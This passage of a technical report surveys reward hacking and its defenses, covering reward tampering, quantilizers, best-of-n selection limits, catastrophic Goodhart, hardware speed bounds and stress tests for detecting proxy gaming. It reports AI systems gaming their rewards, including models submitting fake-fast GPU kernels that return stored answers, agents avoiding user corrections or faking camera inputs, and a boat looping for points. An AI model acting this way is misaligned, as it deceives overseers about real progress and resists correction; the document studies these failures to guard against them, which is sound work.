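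The same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be an important part of the solution. Their method also requires solving a planning problem during inference, covers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and assumes that designers' errors are independent rather than systematic. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), still needs a prior over true rewards, so the objections to guessing a prior apply to it too.

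A more basic limit is that the method assumes the written reward is correct in the training environment. If the designers trained the boat on a track that included the lagoon, and circling there earned the most points, the method would treat circling as evidence of what they wanted. The method is better suited to the ReLU kernel, because an agent with the information that the tests used only inputs between 0 and 1 would have reason to be careful with negative numbers.

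### Removing the motive to tamper

Even good feedback may not protect an agent's reward if the agent can influence how its designers update that reward. Everitt and Hutter (2018) consider an agent whose reward comes from a predictor trained on human data in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 per step, while feeding the predictor false data earns −1 per step for the first ten steps and +1 per step once the predictor has learned from that data. Over 100 steps, honest work earns 50 and the false data earns −10 + 90 = 80. Making the predictor learn more slowly would delay the higher reward, but it would also delay legitimate corrections.

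One solution is to have the agent evaluate its plans with the current predictor. The false data then scores −100, and the agent has no direct reason to supply it. Everitt and colleagues develop this idea and several alternatives in their 2021 paper on reward tampering, and compare them in a small grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area.

The user wants diamonds, but the reward function wrongly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also reverse the sign of either reward by stepping on certain other squares.

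| What the agent maximizes | What it does |
|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | Makes both signs positive and collects everything |
| Reward under the current function, knowing that later changes will affect its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Reward under the current function, planning as if the function will never change | Neither avoids the user nor reverses the signs, and collects diamonds after the correction |
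| The user's true reward, with the correction as evidence | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |
| Reward under the function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

Planning with the current reward function is not enough, because an agent that anticipates a correction may try to prevent it. Planning as if the function will never change removes this motive, but then the agent also won't protect the function from accidental changes.

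An agent that learns the true reward directly will seek better information, which is usually good, though it might go as far as interrogating the user. Its designers also have to specify how the user's corrections relate to the true reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so can't learn the relationship. The design based on a safe policy avoids this problem, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Both designs can require a lot of computation.

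An agent could also falsify the reward function's inputs without changing the function itself, for example by taping pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are instead of from the latest image. The agent needs accurate beliefs to predict what it will see once the pictures come off. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes show how the task is really going.

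These designs deal only with tampering, not with how to write a good reward function. They would not have prevented the ReLU kernel's false speedup, which involved no tampering.

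## Stopping short of the highest score

An agent can avoid a trap like the ReLU shortcut without recognizing it. Suppose one in every 1,000 kernels an agent might write contains the shortcut. An agent that looks through all of them and submits the fastest will submit the shortcut. If it instead picks at random from the fastest 10%, it will submit the shortcut only 1% of the time, and the kernel it submits will usually still be fast.

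Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called such an agent a quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper (announced in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted process, such as a person doing the task. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top ones whose base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

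### The bound on hidden cost

Let p(a) be the base probability of action a, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, meaning any harm that the utility function leaves out. A quantilizer takes each action it keeps with probability p(a)/q, so:

expected hidden cost = Σ over kept actions of [p(a)/q] × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ over all actions of p(a) × c(a)

The inequality holds because costs are never negative and the second sum includes every action. So even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times that cost.

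*When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why no other rule has a better guarantee. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, the guarantee fails when all the hidden harm lies in that action. Among the rules that stay within this limit, quantilization has the highest expected utility, because it makes the best actions as likely as the limit allows and gives the rest zero probability. Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions and then maximizing doesn't give the same protection, because the agent still picks a single action.

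*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that lowering q can be dangerous because the results may keep improving until they suddenly fail. If one in every 1,000 kernels uses the shortcut, the agent submits such a kernel 1% of the time at q = 10%, 10% of the time at q = 1%, and every time at q = 0.1% if no other kernel appears faster.

The bound applies to a single choice, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Over ten moves, an agent that always picks from the top 10% can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as the base distribution does, so the bound is useless if the harm depends on the whole sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to tasks with many steps, under an assumption about how costs at different steps are related, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy.

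### When good states are common

Everitt and colleagues applied quantilization to corrupt rewards, where an agent that pursues the highest observed reward can miss nearly all of the true reward. Their quantilizer explores until it has visited every state, then randomly picks a state whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ and stays there.

Suppose a fraction c of the states are corrupt. Suppose also that, for any δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more, so that at least 10% are worth 0.9 or more. The agent's chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most c/(1 − δ), and any other state it might pick is worth at least δ. Therefore:

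average true reward ≥ δ × [1 − c/(1 − δ)]

A higher threshold makes the honest states on the list more valuable, but it also shortens the list, so a corrupt state is more likely to be picked. The guarantee is strongest at δ = 1 − √c, where it equals (1 − √c)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, δ is 0.968 and the agent loses at most 1 − 0.968² ≈ 0.06 per step. If 4% are corrupt, it could lose up to 0.36 per step.

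The assumption that good states are common is strong. In the 0.1% example, it requires about 3% of all states to be worth at least 0.968. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are often sparse in practice, but they think a weaker version of the assumption may often hold because there are usually many ways to earn reward.

The experiment placed the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. Goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

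| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

With two goal tiles, the observed rewards would not have shown which agent was doing better. They averaged 0.921 for Q-learning and 0.931 for the quantilizer with a threshold of 0.5. The quantilizer's true reward averaged 0.621, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across runs, about what one would expect if 69% of the runs ended on a goal tile and the rest on the corrupt one. Quantilization made a bad outcome less likely, but a run that went wrong still earned almost nothing.

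The quantilizer did much worse with one goal tile. An even chance of ending on the goal tile or the corrupt one would have given 0.45, but the agent with a threshold of 0.5 averaged only 0.133. For one corrupt tile in 25, the formula's recommended threshold is 0.8, which guarantees 0.64 if at least five tiles are truly worth 0.8 or more. None of the grids had that many, so the guarantee did not apply, though the agent still beat 0.64 with four goal tiles.

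### Why ordinary randomness is not enough

The other two agents in the table also acted randomly some of the time. The Q-learning agent was ε-greedy, so it usually took the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes took a random one. The softmax agent could take any action but was more likely to take actions with higher estimated values.

Everitt and colleagues use an example to show why such randomness may not help. Suppose one of 100 actions leads to an honest state worth 0.99, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state that shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0. An ε-greedy agent prefers the corrupt state, and 99% of its random actions lead there too. Softmax gives each of the 99 bad actions slightly more probability than the good one. The quantilizer picks between the two states instead of the 100 actions, so it has an even chance of choosing the honest one. If it picked from the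 top half of the actions, it would always end up in the corrupt state.

Sampling from the best policies has the same problem, because many of them may be different routes to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general quantilizer that groups policies by the states that supply their reward, and favors policies that draw reward from many states. The general quantilizer needs far too much data and computation to be practical. In the boat race, circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. They expect a quantilizer to do well there, because an agent that gave up about that much observed reward could choose from many winning policies.

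### Choosing among sampled answers

A language model can use a similar method without visiting every state. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The chance that a particular answer appears among n samples is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single sample. Best-of-n therefore has at most n times the expected hidden cost of a single sampled answer, which is the quantilizer's bound with q = 1/n.

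*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The model writes a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a hack 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Different ways of selecting an answer then give these results:

| Selection | Chance of returning the hack | Average true quality |
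|---|---|---|
| One answer | 2% | 0.74 |
| Best of 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| Best of 50 | 64% | 0.58 |
| Best of 200 | 98% | 0.41 |
| Quantilizer, q = 25% | 8% | 0.86 |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze this tradeoff with a measure of coverage, C. Like the C* of offline learning, it comes from dividing each answer's probability under an ideal policy by its probability under the model, but it is the average of these ratios over the ideal policy's answers instead of the largest. For example, if 10% of the model's answers are correct and the ideal policy gives only those, in the same proportions, C is 10. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the model's ordinary answers. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is:

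loss from best-of-n ≤ C/n + √(nε²)

More samples reduce the first term, because they are more likely to include a good answer, but increase the second, because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 at n = 100. At n = 10,000, the second term alone is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses separate settings for the number of samples and the strength of selection:

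1. Draw n answers and give each a weight of (score − λ)/β, or 0 if that is negative. Choose the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1.
2. Go through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

A larger β makes selection less strict. In the three-answer example, β = 0.05 puts the cutoff at 0.52. The hack scores only slightly higher than the good answer, so it gets slightly more weight, and the method returns it about 5% of the time no matter how large n is. The average quality is 0.88. With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and the best β, the bound on the loss is about 0.09, and more samples do not weaken it.

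The gains in practice depended on the reward model. Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a small model, Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 reduced accuracy by 5.6%, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and their method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the answers were simply right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-n is already close to optimal.

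In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, the average true reward from best-of-n changes direction at most once as n increases. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the value of n where true reward peaks, if there is one. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which returns each sampled answer with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score), where λ controls how strongly the method favors high scores.

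In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy score misleading for only the top 5%. From about 50 samples onward, soft best-of-n with the best λ earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. But HedgeTune needs a set of answers with known true rewards, perhaps from a stronger and more expensive judge, and that set has to include the kinds of error the system will meet later.

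Results for robots have been more modest. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot chose among 75 possible movements, using a faulty physics simulator to score them. When the simulator made the arm respond too weakly, soft selection raised the rate of safely completed tasks from 48.7% to 53.0%. When the simulator misjudged where objects would be, the rate rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. These results use the best of four settings for each fault, so the optimizer's curse applies to them too. No single setting was best throughout.

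### Rare successes and untrustworthy samples

The limit that protects against rare hacks applies equally to rare successes. If one in 1,000 kernels is a real breakthrough, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% will submit one at most 1% of the time. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) make a similar objection to InferenceTimePessimism, which Block helped develop, arguing that it is too conservative because it limits all unusual answers in the same way, including better ones.

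One method subtracts a separate penalty from each answer's reward model score. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and its prediction error on a new answer sets the penalty. On GSM8K, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On two other sets of problems, choosing the answer with the smallest penalty worked better than combining the penalty with the reward model's score. Because the penalty measures how unusual an answer is, it could also count against a correct answer that takes an unfamiliar approach.

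Quantilization also needs a trustworthy base distribution. If q = 10% and the base distribution has the 0.6% exploit rate reported for DeepSeek-V3, at most 6% of choices could be exploits. With the 13.9% rate reported for R1-Zero, every choice could be one. A base distribution that imitates people might be safer, but *When to use quantilization* lists several conditions, including that people rarely cause serious hidden harm when doing the task and that doing somewhat better than they do is enough. Ordinary maximization may be better if hidden losses are small and bounded, and only pure imitation has a guarantee if actions can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as harms.

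Sampling from a model and filtering its answers is straightforward, but training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply in the comments on the newsletter of the research group Forethought. A quantilizer might also build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI suggests that it would avoid this if such delegation is bizarre under the base distribution, while *Embedded Agency* cautions that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers rather than other kinds of agents. If the base distribution builds a maximizer once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q = 10% does so at most once in 100,000, but a single maximizer could then make any number of choices that aren't subject to this limit.

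## Whether a higher score is stronger evidence of error

A quantilizer treats all options above its cutoff alike, however high they score. Shrinkage under normal noise reduces higher scores by more, but it keeps the options in the same order if they are all equally noisy. Neither method rejects an option for scoring too well. Whether an agent should sometimes reject one for that reason depends mainly on how often very large errors occur.

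### When a higher score should lower the estimate

Suppose the true values of an agent's options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Measurement errors usually have the same distribution, but 1% of them are gross errors, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100. If a score V contains an ordinary error, the shrinkage formula estimates the true value as V/2. If it contains a gross error, the estimate is V/101. The agent doesn't know which kind of error the score contains, so its best estimate is an average of the two, weighted by the probability of each kind of error given V.

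Scores with ordinary errors have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and scores with gross errors have a variance of 1 + 100 = 101. By Bayes' rule:

odds of a gross error = (0.01 ÷ 0.99) × √(2/101) × exp(V²/4 − V²/202)

The first two factors make gross errors unlikely at low scores, but the last one grows very quickly.

| Score | Chance of a gross error | Best estimate | Estimate if all errors were ordinary |
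|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 7% | 1.87 | 2 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.34 | 3 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 0.08 | 4 |

An agent choosing among these four options should take the one that scored 4. The best estimate peaks at about 1.90, for a score of 4.3, and then falls sharply. The result doesn't require a precise error rate. If gross errors were a hundred times rarer, the score at which they become the more likely explanation would rise only from 5.2 to 6.8.

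Above a score of about 7.5, the estimate starts to rise again, because the gross errors are also normally distributed and V/101 keeps growing. A score of 101 gives an estimate of 1, the same as a score of 2. For the estimate to stay near zero, the errors need a heavier tail than a normal distribution has. A. P. Dawid (1973) and Anthony O'Hagan (1979) studied this problem in Bayesian statistics. Roughly speaking, if errors have a heavy enough tail and true values don't, a sufficiently extreme observation has almost no influence on the estimate, which returns to the prior mean.

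The opposite happens if the rare extremes are in the true values. Suppose all errors are ordinary, but 1% of options come from a distribution with variance 100, because they are breakthroughs or disasters. The best estimates for the four scores are then 1.00, 2.13, 5.66 and 7.92, so the agent should take the option that scored 8 and hardly discount its score. The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so an agent that saw a million options, each scored once, could not tell whether its high scores came from breakthroughs or faults. Scoring each option again would distinguish the two cases only if the gross errors were random.

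### Heavy-tailed errors in a reward model

Developers of language models face this problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model on human judgments, then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model is less reliable on unusual answers, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

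KL divergence = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the new model's probability of giving answer x, Q(x) is the original model's, and the sum covers all answers. For example, if the new model gives only the better half of the original's answers, each becomes twice as likely and the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty may not help if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Their proof uses a new model that gives answers with huge errors slightly more often than the original. Suppose the new model gives answers with errors above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the original. Those answers contribute at least 10 to its average reward. The table shows the divergence between the two models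 when the original's chance of such an error is 1/t² (a heavy tail) and when it is e⁻ᵗ (not a heavy tail).

| Threshold t | How often the new model exceeds it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 answer in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 answer in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks toward zero while the extra reward stays the same. With a high enough threshold, the 10 could be replaced with a million, so the observed reward has no limit. But the new model gives the same kind of answer as before 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its average true quality barely changes unless the remaining answers are extraordinarily good or bad. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

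Light-tailed errors are much safer, because a limit on the divergence then limits how much the average reward can rise. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

Similar results hold for an agent that picks at random among options scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the average true value of those options approaches the average for all options as the threshold rises. A quantilizer that picks from a tiny top fraction would then do no better than an agent that ignored the scores.

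These theorems show that bad policies with high rewards exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, both reward and divergence would more likely grow, which might still improve true quality. They think failure is more likely when developers adjust the penalty to keep the divergence near a fixed target, as some do. A bounded reward would prevent the problem. The reassuring results are also uncertain because they require errors to be independent of true quality, which does not seem to be true in practice.

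Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with the larger one. The rewards looked approximately normal, except for the larger model's rewards for random tokens, which were ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it, and a sample of 30,000 has only a 3% chance of including a fault that affects one sequence in a million.

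The researchers therefore also searched directly for token sequences that the larger model overrated. The best one scored only about 2.2, and the chat model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. On this evidence, catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical danger for that reward model, though a stronger search might have found worse errors.

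### A ceiling set by the hardware

Speedups of GPU kernels vary much more than these rewards. In the KernelBench tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.43× but had a false speedup of 374× on the ReLU task. Real speedups can be even larger. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, a legitimate kernel achieved 1101× on one task, and more than 5000× on some inputs. The paper's false speedups above 1000× came from early work on another task, where the final, legitimate kernel achieved 93×.

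That second task was to select the 2,048 most relevant tokens from a text. If the text has 2,048 tokens or fewer, the answer is all of them, so the kernel returns them without calculating their relevance, while the PyTorch version calculates it anyway. This shortcut is correct for every text that short, unlike the ReLU shortcut, which failed on negative numbers. The PyTorch version was also slow, since an existing library was already 52 times faster. A rule that rejected all speedups above 1000× would have rejected this legitimate kernel.

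A speed-of-light bound avoids this problem by setting a separate limit for each task, based on the hardware instead of on PyTorch. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's limit for matrix multiplication was a bound of this kind that counted only arithmetic. The full calculation also covers memory:

1. Count the arithmetic operations the task requires.
2. Count the bytes the chip has to move, assuming that it reads each input once and writes each output once.
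3. Divide the operations by the chip's peak calculating speed, and the bytes by its peak memory speed.
4. Take the longer of the two times, because the chip can calculate and move data simultaneously.

Lin and colleagues give an example from a language model, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. It moves about 126 megabytes and needs 427 operations per byte, about 54 billion in total. An Nvidia B200 chip moves 8 terabytes a second, so moving the data takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer, 0.06 milliseconds, which sets the lower limit on the runtime.

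Memory bandwidth limits how fast ReLU can run. For an array of a billion four-byte numbers, the chip must read 4 gigabytes and write 4 gigabytes, which takes at least 1 millisecond on a B200. A kernel that returns its input unchanged moves almost no data and finishes far sooner, so the bound would expose the ReLU shortcut even if nobody had tested negative numbers. But the bound could also flag the legitimate token-selection kernel if it were calculated by counting all the operations in the PyTorch version.

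In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a team at NVIDIA used such bounds to check kernels written by three OpenAI models, which had 40 attempts at each of 59 KernelBench tasks. The team flagged any kernel whose running time was more than 10% below the bound. They allowed the models to use 16-bit arithmetic, which is faster than the 32-bit arithmetic in the task descriptions, so a 32-bit bound would have led them to flag legitimate kernels. They therefore calculated the bound for 16-bit arithmetic.

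The check rarely flagged anything, because most of the cheating kernels were not fast enough to exceed the limit. In one setup, GPT-5.2's kernels had an average speedup of 2.85× after Hari and colleagues removed the illegitimate ones. Without filtering, the average would have been 5.34×, or 1.9 times as high. Even that is below the 7.46× average that kernels running exactly at the limit on every task would have reached.

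Most of the rejections came from two other checks. In one, a language model read each kernel's code alongside a description of the required work. The other flagged kernels that only called existing library functions. Such kernels work correctly, but the study was about writing new ones, so some of the inflation reflects the study's rules and not cheating. For GPT-5-mini, library calls alone would have raised the average from 1.27× to 2.28× in one setup. Hari and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's inflation mainly to exploits, such as returning stored answers or skipping a step. When they told GPT-5-mini not to cheat, the number of attempts flagged as cheating fell from 9 to 1 in one setup but rose from 50 to 95 in another.

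Lin and colleagues likewise relied on runtime checks and a language model's review of the code, not on the bound, to reject 14.5% of their agent's submissions.

Hari and colleagues also applied their code review to Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, which was once advertised as making kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Sakana's public archive holds about 30,000 of the system's kernels. For each of the 59 tasks, the reviewers started with the fastest kernel marked as correct and moved to the next fastest whenever they rejected one. They reviewed 450 kernels and accepted 52, which had an average speedup of 1.13×. These results don't show that the fastest kernels were the most likely to be fake, because most of the rejections may have come from the five tasks on which every candidate failed.

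### An exploit that scored only 20% more

The best-known case of an agent exploiting its reward did not involve an implausible score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progressing around it. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and had included the game in an internal benchmark.

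The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average. An engineer who saw only the score would have had little reason to doubt it, because Double DQN's median score on the Atari games was already about 15% above a human tester's.

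The score was about as likely without an exploit as with one (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it was hardly evidence of an exploit. But the exploit was obvious to anyone who watched the boat, which suggests looking at an agent's behavior instead of its score.

### Comparing an agent with one that people trust

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to automate this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four settings: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged, which kept highway traffic fast but left their own passengers stuck.

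In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size. The drops would have been hard to predict from past results. In most settings, the observed and true rewards were positively correlated even for fully trained agents.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether software could identify the bad agents without seeing the true reward. They gave it a trusted agent, usually a small one, that people had judged acceptable. As an unknown agent ran, the software repeatedly compared the probabilities that the two agents gave each action in the same situation. It then used either the average or the range of these differences as a suspicion score.

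The table shows how often a randomly chosen bad agent got a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Setting and flaw | Agents | Using the average | Using the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, goals weighted wrongly | 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
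| Traffic bottleneck, goals weighted wrongly | 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Both versions fell below 60% on at least one task. A third version, which used another measure of difference, scored 45.2% on the epidemic task. The samples were small, with only 42 pairs of good and bad agents to compare in the epidemic task. Still, neither of the first two versions was reliable, and a designer without the true rewards could not have known which to use.

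A more basic weakness of comparing behavior is that an agent that has found a better strategy will also differ from a mediocre trusted agent, so a difference does not show that the strategy is bad.

### Changing what should not matter

A more direct method is to change something that should not affect the score and see whether it does. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, apply this idea to answers scored by a language model acting as judge. Their test has four steps:

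1. Rewrite the answer's format in five ways without changing its meaning, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. Call the average drop in score F.
2. Change the content in five ways while keeping the format, for example by paraphrasing. Call the average drop C.
3. Calculate F ÷ (F + C), with a tiny constant added to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero.
4. Flag the answer if the result is above 0.6, because the score then depends mostly on format.

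Two of their examples show why this can work when the size of the score does not. The judge gave one answer 8.2 out of 10 and another 8.1, while people gave them 5.1 and 7.9. The ratio was about 1.6 for the first answer (F = 0.31, C = −0.12) and about 0.35 for the second (F = 0.08, C = 0.15), so only the first exceeds the threshold.

The formula is flawed, though, because the ratio falls outside the range 0 to 1 when C is negative, as in the first example. Akter and colleagues state that this never happens. If F had been 0.10 instead of 0.31, the ratio would have been −5, and the answer would have passed even though its score still depended on format, not content.

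The researchers combined this stress test with two others, one that checks the reasoning in an answer and one that tracks whether the judge's scores still agree with people's. On 1,200 examples labeled by people, 72 to 74% of the answers the combination flagged were exploiting the judge, and it caught 75 to 79% of all such answers. The ranges reflect differences between the paper's tables. Removing the stress test lowered F1, which combines these two rates, from 0.734 to 0.694.

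Those figures depend on how common exploits are. About 17% of the examples were exploits, and the detector wrongly flagged about 6% of honest answers. If only 1% of answers were exploits, as in the audit of KernelBench, about 11% of the flagged answers would be exploits.

The stress test also catches a much smaller share of exploits that survive a change of format. Used alone, it caught 76% of the exploits that depended on format, but only 14% of confident false statements, 12% of answers that flattered the user's opinions and 18% of invented citations. Tracking agreement with people caught 67 to 71% of these, but it requires the human judgments that the automated judge was supposed to replace.

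The method is easier to apply to kernels. When Zhang and colleagues flipped the signs of the test inputs, a correct ReLU kernel had to pass, because the definition of ReLU covers negative numbers. It is harder to guarantee that a rewritten text keeps its meaning. Akter and colleagues checked their rewrites automatically, and people agreed 87% of the time that the meaning was the same. When a rewrite failed the automatic check, the rate of false alarms rose from 6% to 18%.

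The paper also reports good results for reinforcement learning. Across 15 environments, it says, 78% of the episodes flagged by its six detectors were real exploits, and the detectors caught 82% of exploits. But some of the detectors compare the observed reward with the true one, and none, as the paper describes them, changes the environment and measures the score again. The detectors did flag a re-creation of the boat-racing agent, by comparing the targets it hit with its progress in the race. OpenAI could have made the same comparison in 2016 if it had measured that progress.

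A useful stress test for the boat would stop the targets from reappearing. A boat that finished the course would score about the same as before, since it passes each target once, while the circling boat would lose nearly all its points. But a designer would choose that test only if they already suspected that the reappearing targets were the problem.

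## What doubt costs when the high return is real

Bing's staff doubted the 12% rise in revenue from their new ad layout, so they repeated the trial and lost little by doing so. An algorithm that automatically rejected such results would have lost the revenue without anyone finding out. The strongest argument against automatic rejection is that an agent soon collects evidence of its mistake when it wrongly accepts an option, but not when it wrongly rejects one.

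### Why optimism corrects itself

Many agents that gather their own data follow a rule called optimism under uncertainty. They choose the option with the highest upper bound, which is its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger the less the agent has tried it. An option can have a high upper bound because it is good or because the agent has barely tried it. Trying it yields a high reward in the first case and information in the second.

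Suppose option A always pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 with a probability of 80% and 0 otherwise. (Researchers call this a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine.) An agent tries each option once, and B happens to pay 0. With the earlier margin of 1.36/√n, the bounds are:

| | A after 1 try | A after 3 tries | A after 100 tries | B after 1 try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | −0.86 | −0.29 | 0.36 | −1.36 |
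| Upper bound | 1.86 | 1.29 | 0.64 | 1.36 |

A pessimistic agent chooses A. Every further try raises A's lower bound, while B's stays at −1.36, so the agent never tries B again and loses an average of 0.3 per choice. This happens in 20% of runs. An optimistic agent also chooses A at first, but returns to B after A's third try. The chance that it permanently gives up on B is about three in a million, and standard versions of the rule remove that risk by letting the bonus grow slowly over time.

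Pessimism can also make an agent keep choosing a worse option after one lucky result. Suppose B returns 1 only 20% of the time, but its first try succeeds. B's lower bound is then −0.36, so the pessimistic agent chooses B. More tries shrink B's penalty faster than they reduce its average, while A's penalty stays large because A has only one record. The agent therefore stays with B and loses about 300 over 1,000 choices. An optimistic agent also overrates B, but it gives B up after roughly 25 tries and loses only 7 or 8.

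### Good behavior from wrong rewards

An offline agent cannot go back and try B during training, so it has a better reason to be pessimistic. But its pessimism can influence its behavior more than the reward does. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 offline agents to study this, using five algorithms, 15 sets of D4RL recordings and 15 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Some agents learned from the true rewards. Others learned from rewards that were all zero, random, or the true rewards with their signs reversed.

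Hopper, one of the robots, earns 1 for each step it stays upright, plus a bonus for moving forward. The table shows scores for ATAC, an algorithm whose training pushes value estimates down as far as the recordings allow. The researchers deleted the moments when Hopper and the two-legged Walker fell over, but had nothing to delete for HalfCheetah because its runs never end early.

| Recordings | Average score in the recordings | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
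|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random play | 1.2 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 44.3 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, a policy's training history | 15.0 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Walker, partly trained policy | 62.0 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, partly trained and expert policies | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

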